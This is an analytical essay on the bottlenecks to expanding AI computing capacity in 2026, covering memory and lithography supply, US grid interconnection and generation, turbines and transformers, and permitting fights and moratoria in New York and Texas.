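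AI companies have taken memory from other buyers. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory made for an AI chip uses as much wafer area as three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which could have gone into phones. Patel estimated that the memory in an iPhone, which used to cost Apple about $50, cost about $150 by March. He predicted that phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026, with makers of cheap phones losing the most. PC shipments fell by more than 20% in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by HK01. Consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand in March, so AI and other business buyers could only slightly more than double their supply by taking all the memory that now goes to consumers.

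Buyers are also reserving supply years ahead. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity under contracts of three to five years. The Czech site Root.cz reports in *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) that SK Hynix has sold more than half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts. HK01 claims that customers have already booked all of SK Hynix's capacity through 2029, which is hard to reconcile with Root.cz's figure.

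SK Hynix has given the longest forecasts of the shortage. In March, Chey predicted that supply would fall more than 20% short of demand through 2030, because extra wafers take at least four to five years (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, 2026). In July, the company's chief executive said that 2027 would be the worst year and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). In its October results, the company again forecast a shortage through 2030, citing difficult manufacturing processes and slow construction (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026). Samsung gave a shorter forecast, warning that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, 2026).

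SK Hynix's date deserves some skepticism, because a company negotiating long contracts has a reason to predict a long shortage. Samsung has the same incentive but gave an earlier date, which also fits Patel's schedule for new factories. But SK Hynix plans to double its wafer capacity in five years, which is only about 15% growth a year. If its competitors expand as cautiously and AI demand keeps growing at near its recent pace, 2030 is plausible.

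### Can leading-edge chips double every year?

Several commenters on Binder's first post about an automated economy raised this problem. One had thought that doubling cutting-edge chip production each year would probably be the main bottleneck, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that building more capacity in parallel could make up for long lead times. The commenter doubted that any amount of spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling, if not the first.

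If factories take three years to build, an industry that doubles every year must have a huge amount of capacity under construction at once. It will be eight times its present size in three years and sixteen times in four. To complete the fourth doubling on time, it must start building factories this year with eight times its present total capacity.

Binder's economy could afford this because data centers make up only half a percent of its output, but in today's loop, computing hardware is the largest cost of a data center. Even so, chip factories are cheap compared with the chips they make. In an interview he conducted, Dwarkesh Patel put TSMC's total investment over three years at $100 billion and Nvidia's yearly earnings at $160 billion. According to Epoch AI's account of chip components, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

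But spending more money can't make the expansion start earlier. Doubling the number of EUV machines in use during 2027 would take 340 new ones, and ASML plans to make about 85. Doubling it again in 2028 would take 680, against a plan of perhaps 110. Zeiss would have to supply about 12,000 mirrors that year, six times what the plan requires, and would need the equipment and trained staff almost immediately. Memory buyers have already paid several times the old price and still have to wait for factories to be built. The critics are therefore right about the years until about 2030. The guess about the fourth doubling also looks right, because AI would need every existing and planned EUV machine soon after its third doubling.

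Another commenter pointed out that production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up. Older machines can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV light, as Chinese factories do. Patel thinks AI companies may eventually become desperate enough to use these chips, but he expects them to perform far worse because data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, a much bigger gain than the increase in raw computing speed. Both generations use the same class of manufacturing process, so this gain came mostly from better design, and some of it would carry over to older processes. Older chips could add some computing capacity, but they would need more electricity and more data centers.

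Other ways around the EUV limit are further off. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by about the end of the decade, which would greatly increase the amount of memory per exposure. Patel expects China to have its own working EUV machines by 2030, but only a few. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

Binder's reply applies to a mature industry in which robots can already polish and align the mirrors. Zeiss could then expand like any other manufacturer, and long lead times would slow growth without capping it. A factory that takes three years to build ties up its materials for about a year and a half on average. Binder used a longer lag of two years for structures in one calculation, and the economy still doubled every year and a half.

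He assumes in his tables that AI has learned this work. Until it has, Zeiss has to train people. In the earlier example, where each qualified worker trains two others over four years, the workforce grows by about 32% a year, close to the 30% a year ASML now plans for its machines.

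## Power plants, turbines and grid connections

By the lithography estimates above, chip factories could make enough AI chips for about 46 gigawatts of new data centers in 2028. People in the industry often say "power" will run out first, but they use the word for several different shortages. A region may have too little generating capacity when demand peaks. Developers with fuel and customers may be unable to buy gas turbines, transformers or switchgear (the switches and breakers that isolate faulty equipment). Or a finished data center may lack permission to connect to the working power line next to it.

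### Generating capacity at the peak

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply the most binding constraint on US computing. Its main evidence is that the country's power plants can meet no more peak demand than they could in 2010. Their total rated capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since then, to 1,318 gigawatts, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand is highest.

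Grid planners count only the part of each plant's capacity that they expect to have at peak demand. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, counts 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those percentages, replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. The 30 gigawatts of solar and 5 of wind that developers built in 2024 add less than 6 gigawatts at the peak. CSIS applies PJM's percentages to the whole country, which it admits is a rough method.

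The grid is short of capacity for a few hours of the year. According to Ostrovsky, it could serve another 76 gigawatts of data centers if data centers cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% at the right times, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year.

Keeping old plants open would also help. As recently as 2023, forecasters expected 70–100 gigawatts of coal plants to close by 2035. At PJM's rating, those plants supply 59–84 gigawatts at the peak. If they closed, utilities would have to replace that supply before serving new customers. CSIS expects many owners to delay closure, but 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old, so utilities will still have to replace the plants later.

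In PJM's market, extra capacity is cheap for a data center but slow to arrive. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available at the peak. The latest, in July 2026, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM then proposed an emergency purchase of up to that amount, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity for a one-gigawatt data center would cost about $200 million a year, or 2.4% of the data center's total yearly cost. However, the new plants would have until the 2032/33 delivery year to start operating. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, has also suspended the purchase until February 2027 while it examines who should pay.

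### From application to connection

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes how a new power plant joins a US grid. Large users go through a separate but similar process.

1. The developer applies and takes a place in a first-come, first-served queue, at little cost.
2. In a system impact study, the grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand with the new project included, to see which lines and transformers would be overloaded.
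3. The operator estimates the cost of upgrading them, and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 happened at this stage.
4. The operator works out how to attach the project physically and quotes a price for that too.
5. The developer signs an interconnection agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time since the application was 34 months.
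6. The utility builds the upgrades, and the project connects.

The median power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Data centers in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years, according to CSIS. In a survey, power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay, so faster grid-connection studies would remove only part of the wait.

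*Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (Wiseman and McHale, 2026) points out that renewable energy developers had trouble getting grid access before data centers did. The queues to connect power plants and data centers now affect each other. A data center may be unable to connect because its region lacks generation, while the plants that would supply it are still waiting to connect.

### Restudies and speculative requests

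Each grid connection study assumes that earlier projects will go ahead. Suppose a wind farm needs a $60 million line, and the grid operator then studies a solar farm assuming the line will be built. If the wind farm's developer withdraws, nobody pays for the line, and the operator has to study the solar farm again. The solar developer may then owe part or all of the $60 million. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill of a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating.

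Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Some applied before they had customers, and others applied in several places for a single project, planning to keep only the cheapest connection. Filing early and widely is each developer's best protection against a long and unpredictable wait, but when everyone does it, the wait gets longer, which encourages still more filing.

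If 28% of requests end in a finished project, operators handle about 3.6 requests for each project completed. Screening out the rest at the start could in principle more than triple the same engineers' useful work, though the gain would be smaller because many developers withdraw before the later studies. The low completion rate also means that the queues greatly exaggerate demand. In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 gigawatts of connections in ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, while ERCOT's record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts.

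Grid operators have responded by requiring higher deposits and proof that the developer has land. They have also adopted cluster studies, which simulate many projects together and divide the cost of shared upgrades. One withdrawal changes a cluster's results less than it would change a series of separate studies. Works in Progress reports that the backlog has still grown, and proposes auctioning places in a fast-track cluster. AI companies would probably do well in such an auction because waiting costs them so much, but the auction wouldn't get the lines built any sooner.

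Texas lets power plants connect before the grid upgrades are finished, provided they reduce output when the lines are full. This "connect and manage" rule is a major reason its queue moves faster than any other in the US. Since 2020, the state has added 28 gigawatts of solar, 15 of large batteries, 15 of wind and 4 of gas, according to Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand*. Other US grids also offer connections without guaranteed transmission, but developers choose guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they request, because a plant without it can't earn payments for being available when demand peaks.

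### The reforms of 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. In *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, Howland (2026) quotes FERC's David LaCerte as saying the agency will dictate solutions if the operators don't act. All six have now filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares.

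PJM's plan is the most sweeping. It would study power plants and large users together in one 12-month process, with one full impact study instead of three. PJM says this should be twice as fast as its current process, but it doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first studies would finish around the end of 2028, and construction of any upgrades would follow. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would be four times its present size by the time those studies finished.

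Data centers could connect to PJM's grid sooner if they agreed to cut their use within five minutes when told to. A data center that failed to do so would be suspended for 120 days the first time and lose the service the second time. Losing power for 120 days would cost a one-gigawatt data center about $2.5 billion, so a careful owner would install batteries or generators as insurance. New England's grid operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. These rules would make it easier to get permission to connect, but would add to the demand for equipment that is also scarce.

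The division of legal authority between FERC and the states also slows reform. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan that would have cut off large new users first in an emergency unless they had arranged matching generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC allowed PJM to keep a registry of large users. *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Fox 32 Chicago) quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner, who wants the states to decide which customers lose power first.

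### Turbines and transformers

Developers with permission to build a gas plant may still have to wait years for a turbine. In 2025, the three main manufacturers, GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens, already had orders stretching past 2028. CSIS noted that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but that a plant whose equipment was ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. The Power Bill's *AI Power Demand and the US Generation Build-Out*, a less established source, says that large turbines are sold out until about 2029–2030 and cost nearly $600 per kilowatt.

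At that price, turbines for a gigawatt cost $600 million, about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. If the price tripled, the project would cost 4% more. Lead times for large transformers have grown from months to years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, and the wait of two to four years mentioned earlier is typical. Transformers make up 5% of the up-front cost in Bernstein's breakdown, so doubling their price would add 5%. AI companies can easily afford such increases, but other customers ordered first, and new factories take time to build.

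Manufacturers have good reason to hesitate to build those factories. American companies installed over 220 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2001 and 2005, and from 2007 national electricity use hardly grew for almost two decades. A manufacturer that had built enough factory space to keep up with the boom would have seen much of it sit idle afterwards. GE Vernova, the part of GE that makes turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it planned to raise yearly output from about 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 24 in 2028. That is growth of around 10% a year, even slower than the growth ASML plans for lithography machines.

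AI companies can still get more turbines by outbidding other buyers. Developers are planning 85 gigawatts of new gas plants across the United States, according to a Halcyon data count cited by Volts. A rapidly growing share is at data centers. But 85 gigawatts is about three and a half years of GE Vernova's output at the rate it plans for 2028, and the company also has customers in other countries.

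### Ways round the queue

According to Works in Progress, 62% of data centers are considering some form of off-grid power to start sooner or to improve reliability. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 on-site generation will supply more than half of the data center capacity added each year, and perhaps more than 40 gigawatts in total.

Developers can burn gas on site in large turbines, small portable turbines or piston engines. Fuel cells, such as those made by Bloom Energy, turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. Developers who buy fuel cells avoid the queue for turbines but still need a gas pipeline. On-site power usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable, so a site without a grid connection also needs spare generators.

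Once servers are installed, running them can be worthwhile even if electricity is very expensive. The one-gigawatt data center described earlier costs $7.6 billion a year before operating expenses and normally uses about $590 million of electricity. If its revenue would just cover its costs at normal prices, running it is better than leaving it idle until electricity costs 1 + 7.6/0.59 ≈ 14 times as much as usual. Few owners would build a data center if they expected to keep paying such high prices, but many would pay them for the few months before a grid connection is ready.

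Developers can build solar plants within 18 to 24 months, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania. But panels in a sunny place average only about a fifth of their rated output over a year, so each gigawatt of steady demand requires about five gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. All the solar capacity that the United States installed in 2024, a record year, would supply about 6 gigawatts of data centers.

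Cutting use at peak hours costs far less, about $20 million a year for a one-gigawatt data center that sits idle for 22 hours. Ostrovsky cautions that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, so a particular data center might still be waiting for a larger local line. Some flexible contracts also require much more than 22 idle hours. SPP, the grid operator in the central Plains, proposes a service that would cut a customer's power to zero whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour. If that happened for a quarter of the year, a one-gigawatt data center would waste $1.9 billion of capital and equipment costs.

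| Route | Extra yearly cost for one gigawatt | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting use for the equivalent of 22 hours a year | About $20 million | 76 GW nationwide, and local lines |
| On-site gas or fuel cells, if the power costs twice the grid price | About $600 million | Equipment orders, pipelines and air permits |
| Solar and batteries supplying direct current | About $2.3 billion | About 6 GW a year at the 2024 pace of solar construction |

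The solar cost comes from the estimates by Newkirk and colleagues described earlier.

Grid rules can still affect on-site power. PJM proposes that customers who stay connected may subtract at most 50 megawatts of their own generation from their grid use, with some exemptions. A data center with several hundred megawatts of turbines would therefore lose much of their benefit unless it disconnected completely.

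AI companies can also divide their work among places with spare power capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over a dozen sites. The sites would each compute part of every training step, then combine their results. Each would need less than a gigawatt on average, while the largest US power plant generates about 7 gigawatts.

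### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI showed how quickly on-site power can get a data center running with its first large site, in Memphis, Tennessee. When the site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. The company brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a bigger connection, and got a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. The turbines eventually totaled 422 megawatts. xAI planned to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded the lines, and to keep on-site generators for emergencies.

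Electricity from the rented turbines cost much more than electricity from a large modern gas plant, according to CSIS. But by the estimates used here, paying five times the normal price to power 140 megawatts of servers would add about $28 million a month, while leaving them idle would cost about $90 million a month.

xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. After the company installed them, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighborhoods near the site, according to an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*.

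xAI also ran the turbines for about a year without an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment, which it said needed no permit for the first 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, argued that the federal Clean Air Act required one from the start. In July 2025, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, and opponents appealed. So the company had avoided the grid operator's queue partly by starting before another office had given its approval. A developer who had to wait for that approval would lose some of the time that on-site power is supposed to save.

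### Is power the scarcest input?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on the growth of AI training. By December 2025 it was more optimistic. Its *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because companies that buy expensive AI chips can also pay well above normal prices for electricity. Ostrovsky repeats the argument and gives xAI's 122 days as an example.

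CSIS cites the same data center as evidence for the opposite view. It argues that xAI would not have paid so much for rented generators if electricity had been available, and that large cloud companies could not get enough power even for the chips they already owned. The two sides agree that ordinary grid power is slow to arrive and that AI companies will pay to avoid the wait. They disagree about whether an approach that worked for a few hundred megawatts would work for tens of gigawatts.

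The memory shortage of 2026 suggests that power is no longer clearly the scarcest input, if it ever was. Chip buyers would have little reason to pay several times the old price for memory if they expected most of their chips to sit in storage for lack of power. This is only indirect evidence, because buyers may be stocking data centers that will get power in 2027 or later.

Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the present trend continues. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, gives a range of 75–100 gigawatts for the generation needed by then. Those totals look achievable with 76 gigawatts from flexible use and 40 from on-site generation, even if some sites can't use either. Epoch AI therefore seems right about the next few years, at least for companies willing to accept expensive or interruptible power.

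The next doubling, from 100 to 200 gigawatts in a single year, would be much harder. It would mean adding 100 gigawatts, more than twice the 44 gigawatts of gas plants that American companies built in an average year of the 2001–2005 boom. The spare capacity from flexible use would already be taken, and turbine makers would need to have started expanding years earlier. If demand keeps doubling, CSIS's view of electricity could become correct around 2030, even if it was too pessimistic in 2025. Electricity was also the slowest important sector to double in Binder's model of an automated economy, for similar reasons of scale.

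### Power additions in China and the United States

China connected 429 gigawatts of new power plant capacity in 2024, ten times as much as the United States, according to the climate analyst Caroline Wang, quoted in Delaware Valley Journal. American developers planned to add 63 gigawatts in 2025, according to Energy Information Administration figures in Heatmap's *Solar Could Lose Its Cost Advantage Over Gas*.

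Wind and solar made up 83% of China's new capacity, so the additions supply less at peak demand than their total rated capacity. Even if wind and solar counted for only 13% of their rated capacity and the 54 gigawatts of coal and gas for 78%, based on PJM's ratings, the additions would supply about 88 gigawatts at the peak. That is about twice the full rated capacity that the United States added that year, though PJM's ratings may not suit China.

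An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) says China's reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand, has never fallen below 80–100%. US grids typically aim for at least 15%, and a Goldman Sachs analyst expects almost all of them to lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). The Chinese figure may count wind and solar at their full rated capacity, which would exaggerate the gap with the US.

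AI is also a much smaller burden on China's grid than on the US grid. The research firm BNEF projects that data centers will account for 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*.

China's pace is good evidence that factories and construction crews can expand a power system far faster than the United States does now. It is weaker evidence of how soon the United States could do the same, because China has spent decades building more capacity than it needed, and its suppliers have had steady orders throughout. American suppliers would have to expand after a long period of flat demand, without knowing how long the AI boom will last.

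## Permits, lawsuits and local opposition

China can expand its power system quickly in part because it approves construction quickly. Its construction permits typically take three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), while American zoning decisions and federal environmental reviews can each take years. Anthropic has an interest in faster permits because it needs data centers to train its AI system, Claude.

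Approvals can't be manufactured, and a developer can't legally get one by outbidding other applicants. Binder's answer is that some state or country would always allow the buildout. The events of 2026 are the first serious test of that claim.

### Who has to approve what

Almost every approval in the table except the grid connection must come before construction starts. Apart from the legal deadlines, most of the times in it are Anthropic's figures.

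| Approval | Who decides | Projects that need it | Time | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | City council or county board, sometimes a state agency | Data centers, power plants, chip factories, most lines | Months to several years | Refusal |
| Air permit | State or local agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Gas plants, chip factories, data centers with generators | Up to a year by law for large polluters, longer with appeals | Delay |
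| Water and wetland permits | State agencies and the US Army Corps of Engineers | Any project that discharges water or disturbs wetlands | Days for routine runoff permits, years for difficult sites | Delay |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | Any project with federal land, money or permits | One to two years by law, often longer | Limited staff, lawsuits |
| Utility commission approval | A commission in each state crossed | Transmission lines, some power plants | Years (new lines have averaged over ten years to complete since 2005) | Delay, refusal |
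| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Power plants and large users | Four to six years for power plants | Limited capacity |

Chip factories rarely face the hostility that data centers do, but their approvals can still be slow. Micron announced a memory factory near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 but didn't break ground until January 2026, partly because of a long environmental review.

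### Delay, limited capacity and refusal

A public comment period adds a delay but doesn't limit how many projects can go through it at once. If developers file early, it delays them little.

Permit reviews by agency staff also limit how many projects can go ahead each year. Anthropic notes that every agency has a limited number of people qualified to complete permits, and proposes assigning them to large AI projects first. This would speed up AI projects largely by making other applicants wait longer. To complete more permits overall, agencies would have to hire and train more reviewers or give them better tools.

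Refusals matter most in zoning, which Anthropic calls one of the most common causes of failed energy projects. But a refusal stops the loop only if the developer has nowhere else to go. Suppose each county approves a quarter of the campuses proposed to it, and a developer applies in ten counties. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one county approves is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

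If a developer applies in ten counties and needs only one approval, it loses little more than application fees when some of them refuse. But if all ten are in one state and the governor halts permits statewide, the developer has no chance of approval in any of them. A statewide moratorium is therefore a much bigger threat than separate local refusals.

### How far AI can speed up approvals

AI can draft applications, check them for gaps, model air pollution and sort public comments. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes federal tax credits and loans to encourage automated grid-connection filings. It also proposes letting grid operators recover their costs only if they measurably shorten their studies.

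How much AI can shorten an approval depends on how much of the wait is paperwork. Suppose an approval takes 24 months, with 12 for drafting and staff review and 12 for notice periods, hearings and an appeal. If AI makes the drafting and review ten times as fast, the approval still takes about 13 months.

The remaining steps give other people a say. Neighbors need time to learn about a project and respond, elected officials have to vote, and judges have to hear both sides. Skipping a step can cause a longer delay than the step itself. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centers, because the county had not given proper public notice. A legislature could shorten notice periods or limit appeals, but only with political support.

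AI also makes it cheaper to object to a project. A neighborhood group that can't afford a lawyer or a hydrologist can use AI to find weaknesses in a permit application, and officials may have to answer every point the group raises.

### Blocked projects and moratoria

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely cited count of disputes. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years. The later figures come from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

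| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report (two years) | | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

These values overstate the lost capacity, because most of the projects may still go ahead. In the first report, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion and delayed the rest. The number of gigawatts these values represent is also unclear. If they include servers, the $198 billion for the first half of 2026 would pay for about 5 gigawatts, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. If they cover only land, buildings and utility works, the same sum would pay for about 16 gigawatts. Either amount is large compared with the 30 gigawatts that AI data centers had worldwide at the end of 2025.

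Some local governments now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a six-month one in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, has banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Ohio voters approved 21 restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). One Kansas measure bans, for ten years, data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it,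 according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

The 25-megawatt caps prevent developers from economizing on approvals by building bigger campuses. Under such a cap, a gigawatt needs 40 separate sites.

New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes new rules. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). The order exempts applications the state had already deemed complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first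 US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). It also exempts data centers for manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul signs executive order imposing one year moratorium* (2026). The state legislature had passed a separate one-year moratorium in June, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Earlier in the year, Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

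Developers have responded by suing. When Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center in September 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled within weeks and let the project proceed. Other suits claim that moratoria are unconstitutional, according to an August 2026 news roundup in Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors faster economic growth. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers fighting refusals have had some success. Even when a court upholds a moratorium, state law often protects projects that are already approved, so the moratorium mainly affects later ones.

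### The Texas pause

A quarter of the planned US AI buildout is in Texas, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to join the state's grid and halted approvals until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The halt applied to "Batch Zero", the first group of large users that the grid operator, ERCOT, planned to study together. Officials first expected to audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*), but the number later reached 465.

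The August order still let developers build with on-site power. On September 21, Abbott closed much of that gap by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and stormwater permits, to stop approving data center projects until ERCOT finished its audit. His letter set no end date, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Critics said the pause had no clear means of enforcement and did not cover most of the proposed mid-size projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

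The commission had trouble following the order. Within days it mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centers, and it was still clearing construction permits, according to a report by two advocacy groups cited in Kern (2026), *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. In response, the commission suspended the construction permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story. Texas had automated a routine approval, and officials deliberately slowed it again when the politics changed.

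Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Ten days later, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. Normal permit reviews resumed on November 16, eight weeks after they stopped. The first data center permit after the pause appears to have been an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT planned to report its full findings on December 10 and discuss them with the state's utility regulators a week later. If grid approvals stay on hold until then, that part of the pause will have lasted four and a half months.

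The pause probably reduced new capacity only slightly in the short run. Construction continued at OpenAI's Abilene site, where Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1. ERCOT's queue of large users had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the chairman of the state's utility commission expects that much of it will never be built. Many of the delayed projects might therefore never have been built anyway.

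A moratorium under Hinojosa could matter more. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and John Hall, who heads a Texas environmental research center, told Texas Public Radio that extending the pause is largely within her authority. But according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, she doubts she can stop projects already approved. She wants the moratorium to last until legislators pass new protections, which would need the support of the Republican-controlled state Senate. A compromise is plausible because a majority of senators have already signed a bill with rules on cooling, water reporting and tax breaks, but those rules would not take effect until September 2027.

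### Federal shortcuts

The federal government can do little about a county's vote on private land, but it can offer developers its own land. Anthropic proposes leasing sites owned by the Defense and Energy Departments, where developers wouldn't need state or local zoning approval. They would need a federal environmental review instead, which the government has more power to speed up. Agencies could study the general effects of data centers before anyone picks a site, then reuse the results. The government has already completed such a study for solar projects on more than 30 million acres of western land. In July 2025, President Trump similarly ordered agencies to simplify reviews for large data centers and offer federal sites.

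These reviews have also become easier to defend in court since May 2025, when the Supreme Court gave agencies more discretion over how much a review must cover. A power line that crosses only federal land can avoid state and local transmission approvals, and the Energy Department has the legal power to approve some other lines in place of state regulators. But a project on federal land still needs an air permit, and it probably needs grid equipment, which is as scarce there as anywhere else.

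The Building Chips in America Act of 2024 exempted certain subsidized chip factories from federal environmental review, and Anthropic wants Congress to do the same for AI data centers on federal sites. A broader Senate bill would make federal permits easier to get for power projects, transmission lines and mines, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *China, America’s Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*. It would also make data centers of 20 megawatts or more pay for the generation and grid upgrades they need. None of these measures overrides a local ban on private land.

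### Moving somewhere else

A developer refused in one place can usually find another. November's ballot measures covered only a few dozen communities, and the United States has roughly 3,100 counties. But opposition also spreads to neighboring places. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. Texas had spent about a decade attracting industry with tax breaks and light regulation before its pause. The Institute for Energy Research, which opposes such restrictions, says the governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia also support pauses.

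If permissive places are becoming scarce, sites that already have approval should rise in value. The National Law Review cites early market commentary that their value has begun to rise, but gives no prices.

Few builders have moved abroad so far. In 2025 the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity and the European Union had less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper estimates that a large data center takes 24 months from project approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early land permitting, where American opponents have been most effective.

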